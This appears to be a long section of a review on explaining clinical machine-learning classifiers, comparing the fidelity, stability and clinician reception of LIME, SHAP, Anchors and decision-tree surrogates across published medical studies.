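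Scoring an explanation by whether it names the features that are important overall can penalise a correct explanation. Suppose a hospital's decision tree first splits patients by whether they have diabetes, then uses glucose for those who do and lactate for those who don't. Both features are important overall, but the tree never uses glucose for a patient without diabetes. A faithful explanation for that patient therefore omits glucose and scores lower than one that names both. The 2016 test avoided this problem by using classifiers that needed only a few words from each review.

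Li and colleagues conclude that fidelity and faithfulness are strongly correlated, but their results include a clear exception. With the decision tree as the classifier and a sample size of 10, LIME had an R² of 0.53, and a version of Tilia that combines ten runs had an R² of 0.999. Both had a faithfulness score of 96.67%, the highest for that classifier. LIME's linear surrogate found as many of the important words as Tilia did, even though it fit the classifier poorly.

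A surrogate with high fidelity can still miss what makes the classifier useful. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted surrogates to neural networks that predict numbers, then tested the surrogates on the real outcomes. Some matched the network closely but predicted the outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. A hospital's surrogate could likewise reproduce most of the classifier's score but miss the patterns that make the classifier more accurate than a simple risk chart.

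## Measurements on patient records

Few of the datasets in these experiments are medical, and the medical ones tend to be small and tidy. Hospital records are harder to work with because they contain thousands of possible diagnoses, most absent for any one patient, and the outcome a hospital wants to predict may be the same for nearly everyone. Both properties can inflate an explanation method's scores.

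### How closely a tree matches a classifier of diagnoses

Panigutti and colleagues tested Doctor XAI on 1,000 randomly chosen patients from MIMIC-III, the intensive care database on which they had trained Doctor AI. Doctor AI scores 272 groups of diagnoses, and each tree had to reproduce the ten groups with the highest scores.

The team compared masking with two versions that use draws from a normal distribution. One starts from the same real neighbours as masking. The other does not use ICD-9 and picks real neighbours by how much their diagnoses overlap with the patient's. For each method, the team fitted one tree to the real neighbours alone and another to the synthetic patients, then tested both on further synthetic patients. Fidelity here is an F1 score over all patients and diagnoses. When the tree and the classifier each name ten diagnosis groups, it equals the share of the ten on which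 they agree.

| Version | Tree fitted to | 10 neighbours | 30 neighbours | 50 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Real patients | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| Masking | Synthetic patients | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Normal draws | Real patients | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Normal draws | Synthetic patients | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Normal draws, no ICD-9 | Real patients | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Normal draws, no ICD-9 | Synthetic patients | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

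With ten neighbours, the trees fitted to masked patients matched about nine of the classifier's ten diagnoses, while trees fitted without ICD-9 matched fewer than eight. The gain seems to come from the masking, because using ICD-9 only to choose the neighbours gave a match rate of 0.73, slightly worse than not using it.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the team tested each tree on synthetic patients made in the same way as the ones it was fitted to. Masked patients are real patients with a group of diagnoses removed, and those in the test came from the same ten people as those in the fit, so they may have been easier to predict. Scoring all the trees on the same real patients, left out of every fit, would settle this.

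Panigutti and colleagues write that synthetic patients improved fidelity for every number of neighbours, but their table has two exceptions. Both used normal draws and 30 neighbours, and fidelity fell from 0.67 to 0.62 and from 0.69 to 0.47. The fidelities of 0.12 and 0.10 for 50 real neighbours are also strange. Twenty extra patients shouldn't reduce a tree's matches from nearly eight diagnoses in ten to one in ten, and the version without ICD-9 shows no such drop. These low values seem more likely to come from a fault in those runs than from a property of trees, and they make the synthetic patients look far more useful at 50 neighbours than they probably are.

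With masking, ten neighbours, the fewest tested, gave the highest fidelity and the shortest rules. With many neighbours, rule length varied more from patient to patient under masking than under normal draws.

### Agreement when almost every answer is the same

The hits in this experiment look even better than the fidelity, at 0.93 or more in every version. Panigutti and colleagues calculated the hit as one minus the share of labels on which the tree and the classifier differ. Each patient has 272 labels, of which 262 are "no", so a tree that predicted no diagnoses would differ on only ten and get a hit of 1 − 10/272 = 0.96. A tree that named ten wrong diagnoses in place of the classifier's ten would differ on twenty and get 0.93.

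The trees fitted to 50 real neighbours in the two ICD-9 versions had exactly this hit, which is consistent with their very low fidelity. Some of the other trees had a hit of 0.98, which means that two or three of the ten diagnoses were wrong. The trees fitted to masked patients had hits that round to 1.00, so on average fewer than one of the ten diagnoses was wrong. The hits alone hardly distinguish this good result from a total failure.

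The same problem arises with a single yes/no outcome in the data on amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Buonocore and colleagues trained gradient boosting, a random forest, logistic regression and a neural network on 1,756 patients to predict death within six months. They then used SHAP, LIME and AraucanaXAI's trees to explain the predictions for 494 other patients. They define fidelity as the average hit, which for every classifier was 1 for SHAP and the trees and 0.99 for LIME.

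Of the 494 patients, 417 (84%) died. The classifiers' balanced accuracy ranged from 51% for the forest to 55% for the neural network. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of deaths and the share of survivals predicted correctly, so a classifier that predicted death for everyone would get 50%.

Suppose the forest predicted death for 413 of the 417 patients who died and for 75 of the 77 who survived. Its balanced accuracy would be (99.0% + 2.6%) / 2 = 50.8%, which rounds to the reported figure, and it would have predicted survival for only six people. Balanced accuracy alone doesn't prove that the forest behaved like this, since a coin toss would also score about 50%. But the team used default settings, and 85% of the training patients had died, which pushes a forest towards predicting death.

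A surrogate that predicted death for everyone would agree with the forest on 488 of 494 patients, or 98.8%. LIME's score of 0.99 corresponds to between three and seven disagreements, so LIME could have missed all six of the forest's survival predictions and still got that score.

Balanced agreement avoids this. It is the average of the surrogate's agreement on patients the classifier predicts will die and its agreement on patients the classifier predicts will survive.

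| Surrogate | Simple agreement | Balanced agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Always "death" | 98.8% | 50% |
| Right on every "death" and three of the six "survival" predictions | 99.4% | 75% |
| Right on every patient | 100% | 100% |

Balanced agreement is also weak here, because each of the six patients moves it by more than eight percentage points. A sounder test would use many more patients near the alarm threshold, or a neighbourhood drawn from both sides of the decision, as in LORE. If the classifier gives risk scores, R² also works, since a constant surrogate can't score above 0.

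The trees' score of 1 is stronger evidence of fidelity than LIME's. It allows at most two disagreements, so in this example the trees would have matched at least four of the six survival predictions. The significance of this agreement depends on the trees' size, which the fidelity figures don't reflect.

Shah, ten Teije and Volders (2025), in *Can We Trust Explanation!*, dealt with imbalance before training the classifier. They predicted treatments from 60,000 synthetic records of Dutch breast cancer patients and compared LIME with SHAP, but fitted no tree surrogates. Of these patients, 50,889 had no targeted therapy, about the same share as the deaths in the sclerosis data. They used SMOTE to make every label equally common, which stops the classifier from giving every patient the same answer, so a constant surrogate no longer scores well. But a classifier trained on such data will tend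 to overestimate rare treatments in real patients, and the explanations will describe those inflated scores.

### Scores and decisions on four health datasets

An average error in the risk score can mislead in a similar way. *Explainability in action* (Qureshi, Noor and colleagues, 2026) explains a random forest of 100 trees on four public health datasets. It tests LIME's usual linear surrogate, SHAP and a rule-based method, but no tree surrogate. The table gives the forest's accuracy and two measures of how well LIME's surrogate matched the forest.

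| Dataset | Records | Forest's accuracy | LIME's average error in the score | LIME gives the same decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean section | 26,284 | 98.5% | 0.110 | 93.2% |
| Diabetic retinopathy (eye damage) | 1,151 | 67.9% | 0.168 | 53.8% |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 97.1% | 0.117 | 98.3% |
| Early signs of diabetes | 520 | 99.4% | 0.209 | 91.7% |

LIME had its largest error on the data on early signs of diabetes, but it still agreed with nine out of ten of the forest's decisions. The forest is nearly always right on those data and probably gives most patients a score close to 0 or 1, so an error of 0.2 rarely moves a score across the threshold. On the retinopathy data, the forest is often wrong and many of its scores are likely to be near 0.5, where a smaller error is enough to reverse the decision.

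LIME's surrogate therefore matched the forest on about 186 of the 346 test patients with possible retinopathy, compared with about 173 expected from random guessing. A doctor who asked why the forest had flagged one of these patients would have almost an even chance of getting an explanation for the opposite decision.

Qureshi and colleagues subtract the score errors from 1 and report the result as fidelity, which is 0.832 for retinopathy. But if all the forest's scores lay between 0.3 and 0.7, a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would have a fidelity of at least 0.8. Here too, a comparison with the best constant prediction would be much more informative.

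### Perfect scores by construction

SHAP's score fidelity was 1.000 on all four datasets. Its credits and the average prediction add up to the forest's score by construction, and TreeSHAP, the version for tree-based classifiers, calculates the credits exactly. Qureshi and colleagues state that this is an expected property of the method, not evidence that SHAP beat LIME.

A method can get perfect fidelity even if its credits aren't sensible. Suppose the average risk is 0.30 and the patient's is 0.80. A method that gave the whole difference of 0.50 to the patient's postcode would also get a fidelity of 1.000, whether or not the classifier used the postcode, because the measure checks only that the credits add up to the difference. SHAP's perfect fidelity in the sclerosis study likewise comes from this sum, whereas nothing forces a tree to return the classifier's prediction.

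On retinopathy, SHAP's agreement with the forest's decisions was 0.994 instead of 1, a difference of two patients. Qureshi and colleagues attribute this to rounding. If a score lies exactly on the threshold, a rounding error in the sum can put it on the other side.

Anchors, the rule-based method they tested, comes from the researchers who developed LIME. It searches for a short if-then rule that fits the patient and such that the classifier gives the same prediction to nearly everyone else who fits it. The result looks like a path through a decision tree, which makes it the nearest thing to a tree in this study. These are the results when the search aimed for 95% agreement:

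| Dataset | Agreement among patients who fit the rule | Share of patients who fit it | Average number of conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean section | 0.97 | 24% | 2.8 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.94 | 1% | 13.9 |
| Breast cancer | 0.99 | 22% | 2.1 |
| Early signs of diabetes | 0.99 | 21% | 3.2 |

The agreement is high because the search looks for rules that reach the target, so the other two columns are more informative. On three of the datasets, the rules averaged two or three conditions and covered more than a fifth of the patients. A tree with three questions would probably do well for many patients there. On retinopathy, the average rule had nearly 14 conditions and covered about one patient in a hundred. Such a rule nearly describes a single patient, and a tree limited to three questions would have to leave out most of what the forest does. The forest's decision boundary is evidently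 complicated in that dataset, which may also be why LIME did so badly there.

### The same patient twice

Repeated runs are the easiest test of stability on patient records. Zafar and Khan (2019), in *DLIME*, ran ordinary LIME ten times on one randomly chosen patient for each of six combinations of dataset and classifier. They measured the average Jaccard distance between the features in the explanations.

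| Dataset | Records used | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 699 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| Liver disease | 583 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Hepatitis | 80 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

If two explanations list the same number of features, a distance of 0.58 means they share about six in ten of them, and a distance of 0.09 means they share about 19 in 20. LIME was less stable for the neural network on all three datasets. But with one patient per combination, it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the classifier and how much from the choice of patient.

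The paper's own method, DLIME, divides the training patients into clusters, finds the cluster containing the nearest neighbour of the patient being explained, and fits a linear regression to everyone in it. DLIME makes no random draws, so the distance between its explanations from repeated runs was bound to be 0 throughout.

Removing chance has drawbacks. Zafar and Khan used two clusters in every case, so the local model covers about half the patients on average. For hepatitis, 80% of the 80 records leaves 64 for training, or about 32 per cluster, to fit the weights of up to 20 features. Patients in the same cluster also get models fitted to the same records, so their explanations may hardly differ even when the classifier treats them differently. Zafar and Khan acknowledge that a small dataset could reduce the quality of the clusters and the accuracy of the explanations.

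The journal version, *Deterministic Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Stable Explainability* (Zafar and Khan, 2021), repeated the test on every case in the test set instead of one and again found distances of zero for DLIME but not for LIME. It also added a variant called DLIME-Tree, whose surrogate is a random forest of ten trees. Each tree is up to ten questions deep, so one prediction can involve as many as 100 conditions. For each feature, the method adds up how much it changed the average prediction along the ten paths. The output is a list of these sums, which are weights like LIME's and can't be read as a rule.

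This version also includes a test of faithfulness. The researchers trained a logistic regression, whose weights can be read directly, and measured how similar the weights in each explanation were to them. The test is valid only if the logistic regression is also the classifier being explained, because a forest trained on the same data may rely on other features. Over six public and six artificial datasets, the linear and tree-based versions of DLIME did about equally well. Both mostly beat LIME, though LIME was clearly better on one artificial dataset. As with CALIME on the benchmark data, a more flexible surrogate added little once the method no longer sampled the way LIME does.

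Shah and colleagues also explained the same patients repeatedly and found SHAP more stable than LIME. Neither they nor Zafar and Khan tested explanations in the form of a single readable tree. Buonocore and colleagues did use trees and planned to measure "identity", which requires identical patients to get identical explanations, but they couldn't calculate it because no two patients in the test set were the same. They could have measured it by explaining each of the 494 patients twice. AraucanaXAI's trees may well change from run to run, because the interpolation between neighbours is random.

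### Different patients and similar patients

The sclerosis study reports a related measure called separability, which tests whether different patients get different explanations. The figures are the share of patient pairs with identical explanations, so lower is better. The 494 patients form 121,771 pairs. The table also gives running times, which are probably totals for the whole test set.

| Classifier | Identical pairs, SHAP | Identical pairs, LIME | Identical pairs, trees | Seconds, SHAP | Seconds, LIME | Seconds, trees |
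|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.05% | 0 | 3% | 0.01 | 484 | 13.5 |
| Random forest | 0 | 0 | 0.0008% | 7.7 | 539 | 48.4 |
| Logistic regression | 0 | 0 | 8% | 4.6 | 480 | 9.6 |
| Neural network | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 4.8 | 484 | 12.3 |

LIME has a perfect separability score, but a method that returned random weights would too. LIME's weights are decimal numbers that depend on the random sample it draws, so two explanations are almost never identical, even for the same patient. A tree gives the same rule to everyone in a leaf. Two patients with the same rule may well have been flagged for the same reason, so a doctor should want some explanations to be identical.

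For logistic regression, about 9,700 pairs of patients (8%) had identical trees, compared with a single pair for the random forest. One possible reason is that AraucanaXAI starts from training patients. If a logistic regression predicts death for almost everyone, most neighbourhoods contain only one label, and the tree has nothing to split. If 28% of patients had such empty trees, both trees would be empty, and therefore identical, in 0.28² ≈ 8% of pairs.

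A random forest with default settings largely memorises its training patients. It would label the neighbours with their actual outcomes, about 15% of them survivors, and the trees would need many specific splits to separate the survivors from the rest. If this is right, the trees explain how the forest classifies patients it has already seen, although the patient on the ward is new to it and it predicts death for nearly every new patient. Buonocore and colleagues don't report how many trees were empty or how long the rules were, so this is a guess. The risk applies to any method that takes its neighbours from the training data, and a hospital could avoid it by setting aside some patients only for explanations.

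Unlike Tilia's trees, AraucanaXAI's were much faster than LIME, taking between 0.02 and 0.1 seconds per patient compared with about a second.

Qureshi and colleagues give the fullest figures for near-identical patients. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every value in a patient's record and explained the patient again. LIME's weights changed by a total of 0.042 to 0.067 on the four datasets, and SHAP's by 0.0002 to 0.013. The rules changed a great deal. When the search aimed for 95% agreement, the average Jaccard distance between the features in the old and new rules ranged from 0.40 for Caesarean sections to 0.72 for breast cancer.

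The figures for the rules are doubtful because part of the measured instability comes from how the noise interacts with the coding of the features. Many features are symptoms coded as 0 or 1, and the rules contain conditions such as "excessive urination at or below 0". About half the time, noise turns a 0 into a small positive value such as 0.007, so the rule counts the symptom as present, although a forest that splits at 0.5 would still treat it as absent. LIME's ranges could have the same problem.

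The printed example also shows one person with a rule that includes an age of 47.5 or below before the noise is added and an age above 58 afterwards. An anchor has to fit the patient it explains, and noise of that size can't add ten years to someone's age, so the two rules must belong to different people or contain a misprint. If the program mismatched patients more generally, the averages are too high.

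Anchors and LIME also draw random samples, so their explanations might have changed even without noise. Explaining the unaltered patient a second time would show how much of the change is due to chance, and subtracting that amount would give the real sensitivity to a small change in the patient. Qureshi and colleagues warn that their noise doesn't represent realistic variation between patients. For a clinical tree, a better test would alter each value by its measurement error, for example a few mmHg for blood pressure, and leave yes/no values unchanged.

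### Whether the methods give the same reasons

None of these tests can show whether an explanation lists the features the classifier used. Two of the studies measure whether different methods agree, which is a weaker check. Agreement doesn't prove that either explanation is right, but strong disagreement about the same prediction means that the reasons a doctor sees depend on which software the hospital installed.

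Qureshi and colleagues compared how LIME and SHAP ranked the top five features for each patient when explaining the same forest. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average correlation was 0.66 for the early signs of diabetes, 0.46 for Caesarean sections, 0.16 for breast cancer and 0.08 for retinopathy. The low value for retinopathy is expected, since LIME's surrogate barely matched the forest there. For breast cancer, the surrogate gave the same decision as the forest for 98.3% of patients, but the two rankings still had little in common. Many of the measurements in that dataset describe the size and shape of the same tumour, so several different lists of features can lead to the same prediction.

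In the sclerosis study, Buonocore and colleagues compared the explanations for four patients. For the two patients with correct predictions, SHAP and the tree largely agreed, and both ranked the date of onset, the age at onset and one item from the questionnaire on patients' abilities near the top. LIME's top features were ethnicity and whether the disease had begun in the muscles used for speech and swallowing. For the two patients with wrong predictions, the trees and LIME kept their usual leading features, while SHAP shifted weight to other questionnaire items and to the patient's sex. Four patients can only illustrate how the methods differ. The researchers could have run a better test by comparing all three kinds of explanation with the actual weights of the logistic regression, which was one of their four classifiers.

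Shah and colleagues checked the explanations against medical guidelines and found that SHAP's matched them better than LIME's. Agreement with the guidelines measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, since a classifier needn't follow them.

The AraucanaXAI team made a similar comparison for multiple sclerosis in *Predicting and Explaining Risk of Disease Worsening Using Temporal Features* (Buonocore, Bosoni and colleagues, 2023), applying SHAP and the trees to predictions based on 2.5 years of clinical observations. They used the same four measures as for lateral sclerosis (identity, fidelity, separability and time) and again examined the wrong predictions closely to find faults in the classifier. They also used a statistical model to group patients by the course of their illness and gave the classifier each patient's group as an extra feature. A tree can then use the course of the disease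 in a single split, but the doctor needs to know what the group means to understand that split.

These are the kinds of explanation that each study tested and the comparisons it made:

| Study | Kind of explanation | Repeated runs | Different or altered patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panigutti and colleagues | Single tree | No | No |
| Buonocore and colleagues, lateral sclerosis | Single tree, linear LIME, SHAP | Not calculable | Separability |
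| Buonocore, Bosoni and colleagues, multiple sclerosis | Single tree, SHAP | Identity | Separability |
| Zafar and Khan, 2019 | Linear | Yes | No |
| Zafar and Khan, 2021 | Linear, forest of ten trees | Yes | No |
| Qureshi and colleagues | Linear LIME, SHAP, single rules | No | Added noise |
| Shah and colleagues | Linear LIME, SHAP | Yes | No |

### Explaining classifiers that predict poorly

*Interpretability in healthcare* (Elshawi, Sherif and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2021) compares local explanation techniques. It starts from the usual argument for them, that random forests and neural networks commonly outperform simple models such as linear regression and decision trees but are hard for clinicians to understand. The explanations are supposed to let a hospital keep the extra accuracy.

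In the two studies with the most detailed results for trees, the classifiers had little or no accuracy advantage over a simple baseline for the trees to preserve. The lateral sclerosis classifiers were barely better than predicting death for everyone. Panigutti and colleagues compared Doctor AI with a baseline that predicts the patient's most frequent diagnoses from earlier visits. The figures are the share of the next visit's diagnoses that appear among the top predictions.

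| Number of predictions | Doctor AI | Most frequent earlier diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.350 | 0.383 |
| 20 | 0.521 | 0.473 |
| 30 | 0.631 | 0.491 |

Doctor AI beats the baseline with 20 or 30 predictions but trails it with ten, and the trees explain the top ten predictions. Panigutti and colleagues attribute the weak performance to the size of the dataset. On its developers' original data from 260,000 patients, Doctor AI beat the baseline at ten predictions by 0.643 to 0.566. Panigutti and colleagues add that predictive performance wasn't their goal, since the trees only have to imitate the classifier.

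That is a fair defence of the method, but it limits what a hospital can learn from the fidelity figures. A classifier that gives nearly every patient the same answer is easy to imitate, and one whose scores are close to the threshold, like the forest for retinopathy, is very hard. A better classifier for the same patients would draw a different boundary, and a tree's fidelity to it could be higher or lower than 0.89. For patients like those in MIMIC-III, a doctor who wanted ten likely diagnoses would have done better with the baseline, which needs no surrogate because it always predicts a diagnosis on the grounds that the patient has had it before.

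## Studies with clinicians and cases from practice

To find out whether reading a tree improves clinicians' decisions, researchers have to show them explanations and record what they decide, because fidelity scores don't measure this. Few studies have shown clinicians trees or rules, and most of those collected ratings rather than decisions.

### Does an explanation change an estimate?

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2023), in *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support*, tested Doctor XAI on 41 healthcare providers recruited online, including 26 nurses, 11 doctors and a paramedic. Each person read a patient's past diagnoses and estimated the chance, from 0 to 100%, that the patient would soon have a heart attack. They then saw the system's prediction and estimated again. Everyone did this for two similar patients, one with the prediction alone and one with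 Doctor XAI's explanation added.

The main measure was the weight of advice:

weight = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The median weight was 0.12 without an explanation and 0.33 with one (p = 0.003). At those weights, someone who started at 40% would move to about 47% without the explanation and 60% with it. The formula ignores direction, so someone who went from 40% down to 30% would also get a positive weight (0.17).

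Panigutti and colleagues interpret the higher weight as implicit trust, and their abstract reports that explanations increase trust. But when they asked participants directly, they found no significant change in trust in the system, confidence in the estimate or intention to use it. They suggest that people may not have noticed the influence. Any extra text on the screen might also have had the same effect, and a third version with an uninformative explanation would have tested this.

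Following advice more closely improves decisions only when the advice is right. The study included only patients whose heart attack the classifier had correctly predicted, so the advised estimate was always 100% and a higher estimate was always closer to the truth. With a false alarm, the same shift from 47% to 60% would have moved the estimate further from the truth. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether explanations would have the same effect when the system is wrong.

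The text on the screen also differed slightly from the tree's rule. To make the rules readable, the program loosens each cut-off on the numbers that encode a patient's visits to the next multiple of 0.25 and turns it into a phrase. In the paper's example, the tree requires a value above 0.3125 for an earlier coronary angioplasty, which the program displays as the code having occurred at least once in the last two visits. A patient with the code only at the visit before last has a value of 0.25 and so fits the displayed text without meeting the tree's condition.

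Almost all participants preferred the version with an explanation, but only about 68% had no difficulty with it, compared with 85% for the bare prediction. Many found the ICD-9 codes confusing, and one participant complained that it made "the decision making much slower than usual". Others wanted to know how reliable the system was. The team redesigned the screen so that it starts with a plain sentence and shows codes and the full history only on request. Ten members of the team, none with a medical background, judged the new version more usable. The redesign still lacks information on reliability, because Doctor AI doesn't provide any.

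An earlier report, *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2022), gives medians of 0.31 with an explanation and 0 without, from 28 participants. It has the same design and quotes some of the same comments, so the two samples probably overlap, and the later result is not an independent replication.

### Trees for COVID-19 patients

Bergomi and colleagues showed AraucanaXAI's trees to ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, five from emergency medicine and five from infectious diseases. The classifier predicted whether a COVID-19 patient needed a hospital bed or could go home. Each clinician judged ten real patients and saw three explanations for each: a tree, a SHAP chart, and a Bayesian network (a readable model that shows variables as a diagram of linked probabilities). Orłowska's master's thesis on the same experiment, *A mixed-methods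 investigation of clinician attitudes towards explainable AI in medical decision making*, includes one of the trees. The tree predicted "hospital" because the patient's C-reactive protein (a blood marker of inflammation) was 16.2, above the cut-off of 6.725, and the white cell count was 6.4, below the cut-off of 7.545.

The clinicians found SHAP easiest to understand and most helpful, followed by the trees and then the network. Infectious disease specialists chose SHAP as the most suitable explanation in 72% of cases, while emergency doctors chose SHAP in 44% and the tree in 36%. One emergency doctor liked that the trees resembled the flowcharts they already think in. However, emergency doctors' ratings of how easy a tree was to understand correlated only weakly with their ratings of how helpful it was (0.17).

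Two clinicians thought aloud while they worked. Both spent an average of over 30 seconds on each tree, compared with 17 on a SHAP chart. One was confused because breathing difficulty appeared as "less than 0.5" in one place and "false" in another. The classifier stores the symptom as 0 or 1 and the tree splits halfway between them, so the software could print "no breathing difficulty" instead. The other wanted a tree to include X-ray findings it had left out, because they were part of the clinician's own reasoning. Adding them would have made the tree more plausible, but less faithful if the classifier hadn't used them for that patient.

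The clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, although the researchers had deliberately chosen cases so that half the predictions were wrong. Orłowska's breakdown of the disagreements gives these figures:

| Prediction | Judgements | Clinician agreed | Clinician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 47 | 3 |
| Wrong | 50 | 39 | 11 |

If agreement with the system counts as the clinician's decision, the clinicians were right in 58 of 100 judgements, compared with 50 if they had always followed the system. They knew that some predictions were wrong but still accepted almost four in five of the wrong ones.

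Bergomi and colleagues see this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. That is plausible, but we can't tell from this design whether the explanations caused it, because no group saw the predictions without them. The wrong predictions always came last, after five correct ones that may have built up trust. A prediction also counted as wrong whenever it differed from what the hospital did during the pandemic, so some of these patients may have been borderline.

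The researchers also suggest that trees may reduce over-reliance because they take more effort to read. The clinicians gave their verdict after seeing all three explanations, so the study can't isolate the effect of the trees. In two of the 50 cases, the tree reached the opposite decision to the one it was meant to explain, and some clinicians presumably saw those trees.

### How clinicians rate rules

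Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, on a task close to the hospital classifier example. Their neural network predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Thirty-nine nurses and physicians looked at five synthetic patients, all high risk, and saw three explanations for each: importance scores for the inputs, a counterfactual, and an Anchors rule with two to six conditions, about as long as a path through a small tree.

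Participants rated whether each explanation increased their trust in the predictions and their understanding of the model, on a scale from −2 to 2. They also ranked the five features that best showed the patient was at risk, and could change the ranking after each explanation.

| Explanation | Trust | Understanding of the model | Features re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance scores | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
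| Counterfactual | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Rule | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

All three kinds of explanation had positive effects. Importance scores had the largest effect, but the differences were small, and nearly half the participants wanted to see several kinds together. Of the 38 who answered a question about rules, 32 preferred a short list of the main conditions to the full one. A hospital that shortened the rules for this reason would have to check that they still match the classifier's predictions.

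The re-ranking shows that the explanations changed clinicians' views of the patient. The study could not test whether those views improved, because it had no correct ranking for comparison and included no patient whom the model had wrongly flagged.

In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, physicians reviewed designs for a system that helps set ventilators and unanimously asked the team to drop the rule-based explanation. They thought it made the system look simpler than it was, and feared that inexperienced staff would learn unvalidated rules. Two of them wrote of "false security". They also thought that a note saying the rules were only approximate would take up more of the reader's attention.

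### Trials that measured accuracy

No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured clinicians' diagnostic accuracy when they were given tree or rule explanations. The closest evidence is an older study of treatment choice, *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, in which Jacobs and colleagues tested whether clinicians chose the right antidepressant. Without a recommendation, their accuracy was 0.357. With a wrong recommendation and an explanation based on the patient's features, it fell to 0.262, or about one fewer correct choice in ten. Correct recommendations didn't significantly improve accuracy, whatever explanation came with them.

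According to Brown and colleagues, the other explanations in that experiment included rules, and the explanations did not come from an actual model. Wrong recommendations shown with those other explanations did not significantly lower accuracy. This doesn't show that rules are safer, because a smaller drop could have gone undetected. McCradden (2021) argues in *When is accuracy off-target?*, a letter about the experiment, that clinicians above all need to be able to recognise and reject wrong predictions, since even the best system will sometimes make them.

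Results for explanations in general are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviews 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. Trust also rose in some studies and fell in others, although a fall is good when the advice is wrong.

Trials of other kinds of explanation have measured diagnostic accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations modelled on how dermatologists reason. With the explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 radiologists were randomly assigned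 to different formats of AI output and made 2,020 diagnoses.

Clinicians' trust can also rise while their accuracy falls, so a study that measures only trust can miss the loss of accuracy. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 healthcare professionals on breast cancer cases. When the system displayed high confidence scores, the participants trusted it more, relied on it too much and made less accurate diagnoses.

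A similar trial of trees would need doctors to decide before and after seeing the prediction, with or without a tree, on a set of patients that includes some the classifier gets wrong. Even that trial would not show whether patients benefit. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, found no prospective trial in their field that compared AI with explanations to AI alone on patients' outcomes.

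### The variable that gave away the outcome

Developers, rather than clinicians, had the clearest practical success with a tree surrogate. AraucanaXAI's trees for the lateral sclerosis data always split first on "alive", the variable that nearly revealed the outcome. Buonocore and colleagues call this a significant flaw they had overlooked in their preprocessing, and present it as an example of using explanations for debugging.

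The trees were reliable on this point because a split on "alive" was far better than any other. Of the 1,756 training patients, 270 survived, and "alive" disagreed with the outcome for 2%, or about 35. Splitting on it removes about 85% of the squared error in the outcomes, whether those 35 patients were deaths recorded as alive or survivors recorded as dead. Predicting death from "alive" alone would have given a balanced accuracy of at least 93%, whereas the classifiers trained without it scored 51 to 55%. The classifiers' answers would have followed "alive" almost as closely as the outcomes did. The margin was so wide that a new sample of neighbours would give the same first split every time. Splits further down the tree have narrower margins and warrant less confidence.

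A developer can also compare hundreds of trees. Random sampling may put an irrelevant question at the top of one tree, but not all of them. A doctor with one patient has only one tree and can't tell which of its questions would appear in other trees.

The variable "alive" revealed what the classifiers were supposed to predict, so it had no place among the inputs. The developers didn't need to know whether the classifiers relied on it. According to *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, explanations are best at exposing systematic errors like this one. Random errors are much harder to find this way and are likely to go unnoticed when the doctor and the system agree.

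### The case against explaining single predictions

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that doctors shouldn't rely on post-hoc explanations, which are fitted after the classifier, for decisions about individual patients. One reason they give is that an explanation shows which information a model used but not whether it used it sensibly. A heat map may highlight the part of a chest X-ray that led to a diagnosis of pneumonia, but the model could have responded to the infection or to an irrelevant detail in the same place. Readers will tend to assume that the model used the same feature a doctor would have used.

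A tree has the same limitation. In many hospitals, staff measure lactate mainly when they are already worried about a patient, so a classifier that uses lactate may have learned to respond to that worry rather than to poor circulation. The tree would show the same split, "lactate above 2.25", either way.

Ghassemi and colleagues also point out that an explanation is an approximation with its own errors. They would rather establish trust by testing the classifier thoroughly on patients from inside and outside the hospital that developed it. Medicine has precedents for this. As Wang and colleagues note, doctors used general anaesthetics long before anyone understood how they work, and they act on pulse oximeter readings without asking for reasons.

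Rudin goes further, arguing that an explanation can't match the classifier everywhere, because it would then be the classifier and nobody would need the original. If the explanation is wrong for one patient in ten, a doctor can't fully trust any of the explanations, and so can't use them as a reason to trust the classifier. Even with the 96% agreement in the COVID-19 study, a ward reading 25 explanations a day would get about one a day that supports the opposite of the classifier's decision.

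She recommends instead using a readable model from the start, such as a short list of rules or a points score, so that the explanation is exactly what the model computes. She argues that for tables of meaningful variables, such a model is often as accurate as a black box. For example, a list of three rules on age, sex and earlier offences predicts reoffending about as well as COMPAS. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs as well.

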